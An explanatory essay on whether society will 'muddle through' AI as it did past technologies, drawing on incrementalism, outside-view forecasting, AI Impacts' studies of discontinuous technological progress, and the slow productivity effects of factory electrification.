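# Historical base rates for muddling through after disruptive general-purpose technologies

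## What does it mean to muddle through, and why would a forecaster expect it?

To muddle through is to absorb a large change by piecemeal adjustment, without a collapse, a catastrophe or a sudden break in how society runs. Economic historians often describe the arrival of steam, electricity and the computer in roughly these terms. Each spread unevenly over decades, alarmed many people and took away some of their livelihoods, and the societies that adopted it reorganized around it. Many people expect artificial intelligence to go the same way. Testing that expectation against the past means counting cases, which requires first defining what is being forecast and which technologies to include.

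Adults in the United States are about evenly split on this expectation. In June 2025, Gallup asked them to choose between two descriptions of AI. According to Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025), 49 percent chose "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" and 49 percent chose "very different from the technological advancements that came before". Gallup paired the first description with better lives and the second with harm, so neither option fit someone who thinks AI is both unprecedented and beneficial.

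Writers on economic history mostly give the first answer. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, points out that railways, steam-powered machinery and computers raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as today's, and concludes that economics and history should make people wary of extreme predictions. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The pause before the gale*, calls this gradualist outlook the "Acela Corridor Consensus", after the train that links Washington and New York. On that view, AI spreads gradually into office software, logistics and medical administration, and entry-level jobs may become scarcer, but mass unemployment never happens. Pethokoukis shares the view for the next few years but expects the slow phase to lead to much larger changes.

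Past alarms that now look quaint add to the intuition that society will muddle through. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) compares her alarm with earlier worries about novels and later ones about television and social media, and finds the same cycle each time: concern rises, politicians ask scientists to investigate, the research comes too slowly to settle anything, and attention moves to the next technology. These cases are weaker evidence for calm than they look, because by Orben's account people often stopped worrying before anyone had established whether the harm was real. The fears also concerned children's health and habits, not war or economic collapse.

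### Small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave "muddling through" its technical sense in his 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through.'" He argued that real officials choose one main goal, compare a handful of policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and expect to return to the problem before long. Nobody has the time or knowledge to follow the textbook method. In Lindblom's example, an official setting inflation policy would have to list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, work out how each possible policy would serve them all, and pick the best. He thought democracies changed their policies almost entirely through small adjustments.

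He also thought it was a sensible way to work. An official who moves in small steps can learn from the results of earlier ones. Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a summary for transport planners, gives the example of urban traffic control, where officials know a history that outsiders do not. Small mistakes show up fairly soon, and the next step can correct them. But the political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that the method works only when existing policies are broadly satisfactory and when both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same over time. A new technology can change both the problems and the means at once.

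By 1990 the political scientist William Berry had counted at least twelve meanings of "incrementalism" in policy research, and later scholars paid more attention to the bursts of rapid change that interrupt long stable periods. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that Lindblom's full strategy has almost disappeared as a coherent method, though its main rules of thumb are widely used in many applied fields. Forecasters use "muddling through" more loosely still, applying it to whole societies, where firms, families and courts do most of the adjusting with no official in charge.

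Muddling through is easy to confuse with status-quo continuation, the stronger claim that things will stay roughly as they are. An essay in the online magazine The Argument, published around the start of 2026, discusses a chart of three futures for income per person. Two lines show a benign and a lethal technological singularity, and the third shows AI merely helping growth to continue on its existing trend. Even growth of 2 percent a year, close to the long-run American rate, doubles income per person in 35 years and raises it about sevenfold in a century. A society can keep to its trend, handle every crisis, and still become unrecognizable to its current members. The essay also warns against assuming, out of a liking for technology, that AI will enrich everyone smoothly "like the internet".

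### Which technologies belong in the comparison

Most people who make the comparison have in mind general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity throughout the economy, whereas a better bread oven, in Kishtainy's example, helps bakers. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) gave the standard definition, which has three tests. The technology must be pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it, it must have the potential to keep improving for a long time, and it must bring "innovational complementarities", meaning that each advance in it makes research in the industries that use it more productive. For example, better electric motors made it worthwhile for engineers to redesign machine tools and factory floors, and the new designs enlarged the market for motors, which paid for better ones.

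Nuclear weapons fail these tests because almost no sector of the economy has a use for them. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) observe that few people class nuclear weapons or nuclear power as general-purpose, though most would agree that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations. They propose calling such a technology transformative in a narrower sense, because it changes one important part of life in an extreme and practically irreversible way. Antibiotics are a borderline case. Much of modern medicine, including surgery, came to depend on them, which looks like innovational complementarity, but they are little used outside medicine and farming.

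Nuclear weapons and antibiotics still belong in the comparison, because the forecast being tested concerns danger as well as growth. Steam, electricity and computers can show whether economies absorb new tools, but they provide little evidence about whether societies survive a tool that could destroy a city in an instant, as nuclear weapons could, or how they cope when ordinary use slowly creates a hazard, as the use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria.

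The usual definition of a general-purpose technology is also biased. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a version from the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues, which requires that the technology *eventually* come to be widely used. Nobody can tell whether a technology meets that condition until it has succeeded, so the definition leaves out inventions that people once expected to change everything but that never caught on.

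### The inside view and the outside view

The case for consulting such a list comes from the psychology of forecasting. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and centered on two. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

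Fox had just described a reference class, the set of comparable past cases, and its base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within that set. Forecasting from such a record is called taking the outside view. The team had taken the inside view by forecasting from its own plan, the chapters it had already written and its own pace. Out of 100 comparable teams, about 40 would fail, 60 would finish in seven to ten years, and none would finish within two and a half years, the team's most pessimistic estimate. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor and adjusts it for what is special about the case. Fox rated the team slightly below average, which might justify raising the chance of failure from 40 to perhaps 45 percent, but nothing anyone knew justified lowering it to 5 percent.

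The book took eight years, and the ministry never used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view here a fluke, and the evidence was only one man's recollection of other projects. His more general argument for the method is that a base rate already includes events like the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucrats that delayed this project, because such things happened to other teams too. Each was too unlikely to plan for, but the chance that something of the kind would happen was high. Surprises nearly always delay a textbook, but with a new technology they can also mean accidents or unforeseen uses, so the outside view is not only a reason to expect slowness.

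There is experimental evidence that training in this habit helps. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored tournaments in which volunteers put probabilities on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its forecasters to no training or to a module of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to look for base rates and comparable cases. The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome summed over the possible outcomes, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 70 percent scores 0.18 if the event happens, and one who says 50 percent scores 0.5. The trained group's scores were 6 to 11 percent better. The project's most accurate participants, whom its co-leader Philip Tetlock called superforecasters,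 typically started with how often similar events happen and then considered the particulars.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, regards these results as important evidence about how to predict accurately. They apply only partly to AI. The module taught several habits together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of base rates. The tournament questions also resolved within months and concerned a field with many precedents, whereas a forecast about advanced AI may cover years or decades and has no obvious reference class.

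Many arguments about AI begin with that last difficulty. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree over whether human-level AI will transform society disagree mostly about the history of technological change, and much less about the machines. A skeptic points to steam and electricity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil points to a longer sequence, in which each technology levels off but its successor climbs more steeply, and concludes that progress as a whole accelerates. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A forecaster who takes the outside view still has to choose which past to look at. This is the reference-class problem, and the dispute over whether AI is a "normal technology", as electricity was, is an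 example of it.

### Three claims and their tests

"Life goes on" combines three claims: that a technology's capabilities improve gradually, that its use spreads gradually, and that society survives the consequences. Each needs its own test, because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

For capability, the test compares a new result with the earlier trend. Suppose a measure of performance has risen by 5 units a year and stands at 100. The next year, a new device scores 180, when the trend predicted 105. The extra 75 units equal 15 years of progress at the old rate, so this is a discontinuity of 15 years. If the measure grows by a constant percentage, the same calculation is done on its logarithm. For a measure that normally doubles every two years, a result 32 times above trend is five doublings, or ten years, ahead. Ten years is a reasonable line between gradual and discontinuous,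 and a hundred years is a very large jump. By this test, a measure that doubles every few months, and keeps doing so, is gradual, even if people find it startling. The test also misses a trend that bends upward without jumping, so a lasting change in the rate of progress needs a separate check.

A technology's spread begins with the adoption lag, the time between its invention and its arrival in a country or industry, and continues until most of the firms or households that could use it do. Spread that takes twenty years or more in total counts as gradual, since many workers retire and much machinery wears out in that time. Less than ten years counts as abrupt. Radio fell between the two. By the figures Orben cites, Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, and about nine in ten New York households had one by 1936. Productivity gains can take longer. Kishtainy reports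 that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, half a century after James Watt's engines went on sale, partly because the gains depended on moving workers into factories. A technology can therefore spread quickly among users while firms are slow to reorganize work around it, so the two need to be measured separately.

Consequences are the hardest to measure. They count as gradual if governments, markets and courts keep working in recognizable form while they change their rules, and if economic growth stays near its earlier range. They count as discontinuous if any one of three things happens: deaths on the scale of a world war within a few years, the failure of states across a whole region, or a shift within about a decade to growth several times faster than before, even if people welcome it. A society can muddle through by this definition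 while many of its people suffer. Britain did so in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, when real wages stagnated while output per worker rose. Kishtainy retells Friedrich Engels's account of Manchester hand-loom weavers who worked 18-hour days for collapsing pay.

The third claim is the forecast, and the first two are reasons to believe it. If a person gives each claim an 80 percent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent, but society can come through even if one of the first two fails. Nuclear weapons brought a sudden leap in explosive power, but eight decades later only nine states have them. By contrast, steam engines improved step by step and spread over generations, but the industrial economy that grew up around them ended thousands of years in which living standards had barely risen.

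## How often does a technology's performance jump instead of improving steadily?

People who expect a technology's capabilities to grow gradually assume that most technologies improve as steam engines did, and that leaps like the one to nuclear weapons are rare. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, searched the history of technology for sudden leaps to get a baseline for thinking about AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events each put some measure of progress more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

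### How the researchers measured a jump

AI Impacts started with cases where people suspected a jump. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes gathering about ninety suggestions from friends, questions posted on Facebook and Quora, readers who answered a cash bounty, and image searches for graphs with abrupt bends. The researchers then looked for data to test each suggestion. If someone told them that fishing hooks had become much stronger in 1997, they might look for records of hook strength, but also for the price of hooks or the number of fish that one hook could catch. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data and had still not finished checking about fifty. They also excluded measures that could easily be contrived to show a jump, such as one shop's weekly seltzer deliveries to a single street around the time a household there discovered its low prices.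 That left 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings, the ratings of chess programs and the price of books.

Using the capability test already described, the researchers converted each new record's gain into years of progress at the old rate, then subtracted the years since the last record. In their example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the 5 years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. The ten-year and hundred-year thresholds come from this project, which called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

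Because the expected gain is subtracted, catching up does not count as a jump. If a measure stays flat for a century and then makes the whole century's expected gain at once, its jump is zero.

Deciding what the old rate was took the most judgment. The researchers treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they reconsidered with each new record. For example, if a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they might compare a 1992 record only with the trend since 1967. They kept the old rate after one jump but adopted the faster one after two in a row, which keeps a lasting speed-up from being counted as an endless series of jumps.

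A jump is surprising only if it breaks an established trend. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, is calculated as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but hardly anyone had been trying to cross it. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and the group called it robust if it did. Where records are sparse or noisy, a new point may miss the fitted line only because the line was a poor estimate of the trend. Grace expected to find more small errors in the data, but would have been surprised if better work had added or removed more than three events, from a total of ten.

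### What they found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) counted 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Twenty were robust, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from only ten events, because one event can break several trends. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, for instance, set a record for passengers and another for military loads. All but one of the ten events fall between 1858 and 1987, though sparse earlier data may partly explain that.

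| Event | Year | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
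| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a human-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

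Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump, and 20 had a jump of some kind. The two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, had none.

For the average trend, the chance of a large, robust jump in any given year was about 0.1 percent, yet such jumps supplied about 14 percent of all the progress. For example, if a measure gains one unit a year for a thousand years and a jump in one of those years adds another 163 units, the jump takes up 0.1 percent of the years but supplies 14 percent of the progress (163 of 1,163 units). The 0.1 percent figure is the better starting point for estimating whether a jump will come next year, and the 14 percent figure for estimating how a technology will get from its present level to a much higher one, whenever that happens. The yearly rate also depends heavily on how the years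 are averaged. Pooling every year of every trend gives a rate of only about 0.02 percent, because the pool includes thousands of years with hardly any data.

All these percentages are biased because the researchers went looking for trends with jumps in them, so Grace treats 32 percent as at best an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. The researchers may also have missed jumps in trends they examined for only part of their history, but that error is probably smaller. Grace still came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed. Many promising early suggestions had turned out to be smooth trends, which she took as a sign that jumps were rare, but the team later found jumps in places where it was not particularly looking. AI Impacts nevertheless put the default chance of any particular large jump, for a technology about which nothing special is known, at "quite low".

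Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are an example. After their discovery in 1911, the highest temperature at which one worked rose by about 0.4 degrees a year. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found a new kind of superconductor, a ceramic, and within a year a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin. From then on the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

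Grace made this count quickly and warned against relying on it. If it holds up, further fast progress is more likely after a jump than a return to the old trend. But the fast phase can be short. Egyptian builders went from a 62-meter pyramid to a 146-meter one in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. Progress can also speed up without a clear jump. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, but output did not rise much more in the century of the press's invention than in nearby centuries.

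### Flight, missiles and a very large ship

The 1919 transatlantic flight shows how a record can jump while the engineering behind it advances steadily. Ocean liners' best average speed across the Atlantic rose gradually from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. The extra 80 knots equaled about 361 years of progress at the ships' rate. Ten years had passed since the last record, so the flight was about 351 years ahead of the trend.

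Airplanes had been getting faster for years before they broke the Atlantic record. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner six years later. Had it been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But a plane had to fly some 1,600 miles without stopping to compete, and the early ones flew a few hundred feet. Planes therefore got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and when they could finally cross the ocean, the record reflected all those gains at once. Speed records for aircraft in general rose much more evenly. Between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress in them, a 19-year jump in 1956.

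Physics made the jump even larger for intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile coasts without power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when its engines stop. Any ballistic missile that can cross the Atlantic must therefore travel at thousands of miles an hour, far faster than the planes of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone who had noticed rocket speeds rising faster than plane speeds could have forecast the jump before the first successful Soviet test in August 1957. Someone who watched only the fastest way of delivering a bomb would have had no warning. Whether a jump is a surprise can therefore depend on whether people are following the right trend, which may still be far below the record.

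The steamship *Great Eastern*, designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. No complete series of the world's largest ships exists, so the researchers compared it with the largest British warships and found a jump equal to about 400 years of progress at the earlier rate. Its owners meant it to carry emigrants to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. A boiler exploded on its maiden voyage and killed six people. The ship never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and it became useful only when a new company bought it to lay telegraph cable. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Shipping went on much as before, although the project measured this as a longer jump than the first Atlantic flight.

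The Paris Gun was a similar case. German forces used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, and its shells rose about 25 miles. It fired a small payload, needed frequent new barrels and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Engineers may have had the ability to build such a gun for years but no reason to. When few people are trying hard to improve a measure, one determined builder can push it far ahead, often with few consequences.

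### A list that nobody chose for its jumps

Grace left open what a more random sample of trends would show. In October 2020 Nuño Sempere, who had earlier studied ship sizes for the project, tried to approximate such a sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, reasoning that its editors had not been thinking about jumps when they compiled it. The technologies range from aviation and aluminum to condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. After reading briefly about each, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He classed 12 of the definite or possible jumps as big, or 24 percent of the sample. These were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminum production, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor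 and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

Sempere also estimated how long such jumps take to arrive. The average wait from a technology's first mention was 1,055 years, or a chance of about 0.1 percent a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. That average includes centuries in which people worked with ideas about flight and printing, so he dropped printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average wait fell to 88 years, which suggests a chance of about 1 percent a year for a technology that has a big jump at all. Individual waits ranged from 13 to 163 years, so the average does not predict any one case well.

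Sempere's sample is less biased than the AI Impacts collection, but his measurements are less rigorous, and he suspected that his interest in jumps would lead him to see too many. A researcher from AI Impacts replied with a partial check. The group had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies, seven of which Sempere had classed as big jumps. Its data showed jumps in only three of the seven, all large and robust. If the same proportion held for all twelve of his big jumps, about five of the 50 technologies would remain, or 10 percent. That is close to Sempere's own lower estimate of 8 percent, which assumes that a third of his big jumps would survive closer study. He thought the stricter standard excluded some real jumps for lack of good data, such as the fall in book prices after Gutenberg.

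In September 2021 a group of AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated whether AI would improve gradually up to and beyond the human level. In their *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, 5 percent came up repeatedly as a starting estimate of the probability of a sudden leap. Sempere replied with his table and said that the rate he had found was much higher.

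Rohin Shah, who had taken part in the debate, accepted 24 percent as a reasonable chance that a field has a big jump *at some point* in its history. But the debate was about a jump at one particular moment, when AI first reaches roughly human ability. If a field's history is divided into ten equal stages and a jump is equally likely in each, an overall chance of 24 percent means less than 3 percent for any single stage. Shah gave three more reasons for a lower estimate. People had worked on AI for about sixty years, and the more a field has been worked on, the fewer easy discoveries remain. Nobody could name anything that would cause the jump, whereas he thought people could have used physics to foresee the jumps in nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. And the jump under debate, from systems with modest effects to one that could destroy humanity,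 was far bigger than most of those on the list. Together these reasons brought his estimate well below 5 percent, before he allowed for the chance that the whole argument was mistaken.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a jump being no more likely at the human level than anywhere else. Jumps do not occur at random points along a curve. Planes broke the Atlantic record exactly when they became able to cross the ocean, because crossing was a threshold. If matching human researchers is a similar threshold, past which abilities that had been of little use suddenly combine, the chance of a jump there could be much higher than one stage's share. If it is only a label for one point on a steady climb, Shah's reasoning holds. Another commenter noted that the estimate for AI should start low for Shah's reason, then rise or fall with evidence about the human level in particular. A base rate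 from 50 technologies cannot show whether matching human researchers is a threshold.

### Smooth by which measure?

Shah also went through the twelve big jumps and asked, for several, what had jumped. Petroleum use took off after 1850, but any better product spreads quickly when it replaces a worse one. He thought the relevant question was whether people's ability to heat a home or travel a long distance had jumped. The transistor Sempere had in mind was the type engineers later used as the basis for integrated circuits. At first it was slower and less reliable than its rival. Another commenter pointed to figures from the economist William Nordhaus, in which the cost of computation fell at practically the same rate before and after this type appeared in 1959.

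AI Impacts' data include many technologies that jumped on one measure but not on another. It estimates that the 1858 telegraph cable was a jump equal to 2,085 years of earlier progress in the speed of sending a 140-character message across the Atlantic. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after about a month. Measured by how much information a line can carry multiplied by distance, telecommunication improved smoothly from 1840 to 2015. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power for a given weight, but did not clearly improve explosive power for a given cost.

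A commenter on Sempere's original post concluded that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is almost useless for thinking about AI. The commenter argued that a historian with enough archives and hindsight can find some quantity that rose smoothly through almost any event, including the Industrial Revolution or the coronavirus pandemic. A few specialists may have tracked that quantity at the time without knowing what it meant. European ship sizes may have grown smoothly, for example, but that would not have helped the Aztecs. The commenter suggested asking instead whether a change outran the ability of other large groups to understand it and respond.

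Sempere replied that he had not smoothed anything away. He counted radar as a big jump even though it went through many versions during the Second World War, each a little better than the last, because it improved so fast that German submarines quickly became much less effective. His answer defends his list better than it defends the project's formula, which does not account for whether anyone could react. Even if a historian can always find a measure that improves smoothly, someone looking for jumps can nearly always find a measure that shows one, which is why AI Impacts excluded seltzer deliveries.

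The choice of curve matters as much as the choice of measure. The 351-year jump in 1919 assumes that liners had been gaining a fixed number of knots each year. If the same records are read as steady growth of about 1.3 percent a year, the jump is only about 100 years. The *Great Eastern*'s jump is even more sensitive to the choice of curve. The warships it was compared with grew faster and faster, and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, fits them well. Against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead, but the curve also implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. A formula chosen afterward to remove a jump can therefore produce absurd forecasts. AI Impacts usually kept to straight lines and steady percentages, simple curves that left the researchers less room to choose the answer. But for radio, the group fitted a curve whose growth rate itself grows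 exponentially, and Shah, who generally favored the gradual view, said he would never have picked it before seeing the data.

The researchers sorted measures by how close they come to what people want from a technology: "features", such as the size of a ship; how well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day; and overall value, which also allows for cost. Jumps were concentrated in features, with those 16 trends averaging 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Eleven of the 16 had a large jump, while none of the six measures of how well a product did its job had one. The three measures of overall value had no jumps. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the 2021 debate, suggests this is because a single feature is much easier to push to an extreme than overall value, and some record-breaking features mattered little in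 practice.

This favors the gradual view, with two reservations. Overall value is hard to measure, so the researchers may have missed jumps there, as Grace acknowledged. A feature can also matter enormously even if value for money does not change. Atomic bombs changed war in 1945 because one plane could destroy a city, whether or not the bombs were cheaper than ordinary ones per ton of explosive force.

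Since the 1980s, management scholars have described breakthroughs that suddenly transformed the cost or quality of products, with examples from cement, glass, airlines and small computers. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, reviewed this literature and concluded that no known result demonstrates a statistically reliable jump in performance. In the studies they cite, every field of technology improved exponentially over the long run. They suspected that missing data explained many of the reported leaps. If a technology improves by 40 percent a year and a historian has figures only every five years, each figure will be more than five times the last, even though the improvement was steady.

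That criticism applies less to AI Impacts, whose method subtracts the years between records. Its data have other gaps, though. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear as a jump of more than a thousand years, probably because the researchers did not know about earlier machines. The opposing findings also cover different things. Park and Magee's evidence concerns whole fields over decades, where one remarkable device is a small part of the total, while AI Impacts followed individual records, some of them over thousands of years. Park and Magee also recognize breakthroughs, and their paper presents a way to find them in patents by tracing which inventions joined separate lines of earlier work and shaped most of what came later. They tested the method on the magnetic sensors that transformed computer disk drives. A new idea can completely replace the old technique while performance stays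 on its earlier curve, as the falling cost of computation did with the new transistor.

When jumps are measured in years of earlier progress, even a huge leap can count as small if the technology was already improving quickly. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American project that spent about $1 trillion on one AI system when the largest cost about $100 million. Although that is a ten-thousandfold increase, the computing power used for the largest systems had recently been doubling every few months. By AI Impacts' formula, the leap would therefore equal slightly under four years of progress, too little to count as even a moderate jump.

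## How long did electricity, the internet and other technologies take to change the economy?

A technology can improve for years before it makes much difference to the economy, because firms and households must first buy it and then work out how to use it. Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories did not surge until the 1920s. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, compared this delay with the disappointing early record of computers. By his figures, 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to pass 50 percent. The microprocessor in 1990 was about as old as Edison's light bulb had been in 1900,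 so David thought it too early to call computers a failure.

### A motor for each machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' reports of the time to reconstruct how factories switched to electric power. In most nineteenth-century factories, one steam engine or water wheel drove everything. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even if only one machine was working, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

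When manufacturers first adopted electricity, they replaced the engine with electric motors and left the rest of the factory unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, the motors sat in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Switching made sense for a mill that could bring in power from a dam upriver, and for small workshops, whose small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Steam usually remained cheaper in large plants with efficient engines of their own, so many factories had no good reason to switch in 1890.

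Some firms then divided the work among several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. At General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting in perhaps forty workshops. This arrangement, called "group drive", let a manager shut down one department while the others kept running, and it typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a firm's total costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of them.

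The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, whereas a shared motor had to meet only the group's average load, so unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. But without shafts, firms could place machines in the order of the work, move one without disturbing the others, run cranes overhead, and put up lighter buildings, since roofs no longer had to carry the shafting. Samuel Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His reports came from early adopters, whose results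 were probably better than average.

By 1904 most observers expected unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, to take over nearly all large tools. Yet group drive, in which one motor powers several machines, remained common through the First World War, and an engineer was still defending it in print in 1926. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives several reasons for the delay. Factories built around steam or water power still worked, and scrapping them did not pay. Firms that merely added motors to an old plant kept its layout and missed most of the benefit. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917, as large regional power stations overtook factories' own generators. In the 1920s an investment boom gave firms a reason to build new factories, which they could design for unit drive.

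The table combines Devine's figures with David and Wright's estimate of the electric share in 1919. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had fallen for forty years, partly because firms bought new equipment while keeping the old, then rose by half in a decade. David and Wright also tracked growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not account for. In manufacturing, it was less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then more than 5 percent a year from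 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of fourteen industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common.

Electricity was one of several causes of the acceleration. David's 1990 article linked about half of it statistically to the growth of motor capacity inside factories. David and Wright also point to a change in the labor market. More than a million Europeans a year immigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws ended mass immigration. After 1920 an hour of industrial labor cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Firms hired more carefully, kept workers longer and had more reason to use them well. The forty years between the first power stations and the acceleration therefore reflect the timing of a war, new immigration laws and an investment boom, as well as the difficulty of redesigning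 factories. Applying the forty years to another technology assumes that similar events will happen at similar times.

Electricity's share of the power used to drive factory machinery rose gradually, from under 5 percent to 78 percent over about thirty years, but its effect on manufacturing was abrupt. Over the 1920s, total factor productivity rose by 76 percent in manufacturing, 14 percent in farming, and about 22 percent (2 percent a year) across the private economy. Although productivity growth in manufacturing sped up fivefold, growth in the whole economy did not move far outside its earlier range.

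### Why measured productivity can dip before it rises

A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must also redesign its work, train its staff and adapt its software. These investments cost money now and pay off later, as a new machine does, but balance sheets and national accounts mostly leave them out. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this omission distorts productivity statistics. At first, statisticians count the workers who do the reorganizing but not what those workers create, so measured productivity is too low. Later, statisticians count the goods that the new ways of working help produce but don't count the earlier reorganization as an input, so measured productivity is too high. Plotted over time, the error falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

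Suppose a firm has 100 workers and sells 100 units of goods a year. For two years it assigns 10 workers to redesign its work around a new technology. The remaining 90 make 90 units a year, so measured output per worker falls 10 percent, even though the 10 redesigning the work are building something of lasting value. In the third year all 100 work in production and make 115 units, so measured productivity jumps from 90 to 115, or 28 percent. If 5 of those 115 units are the yearly return on the redesign, like the return on a machine, the true gain in efficiency is from 100 to 110. A complete account would show productivity flat for two years and then 10 percent higher.

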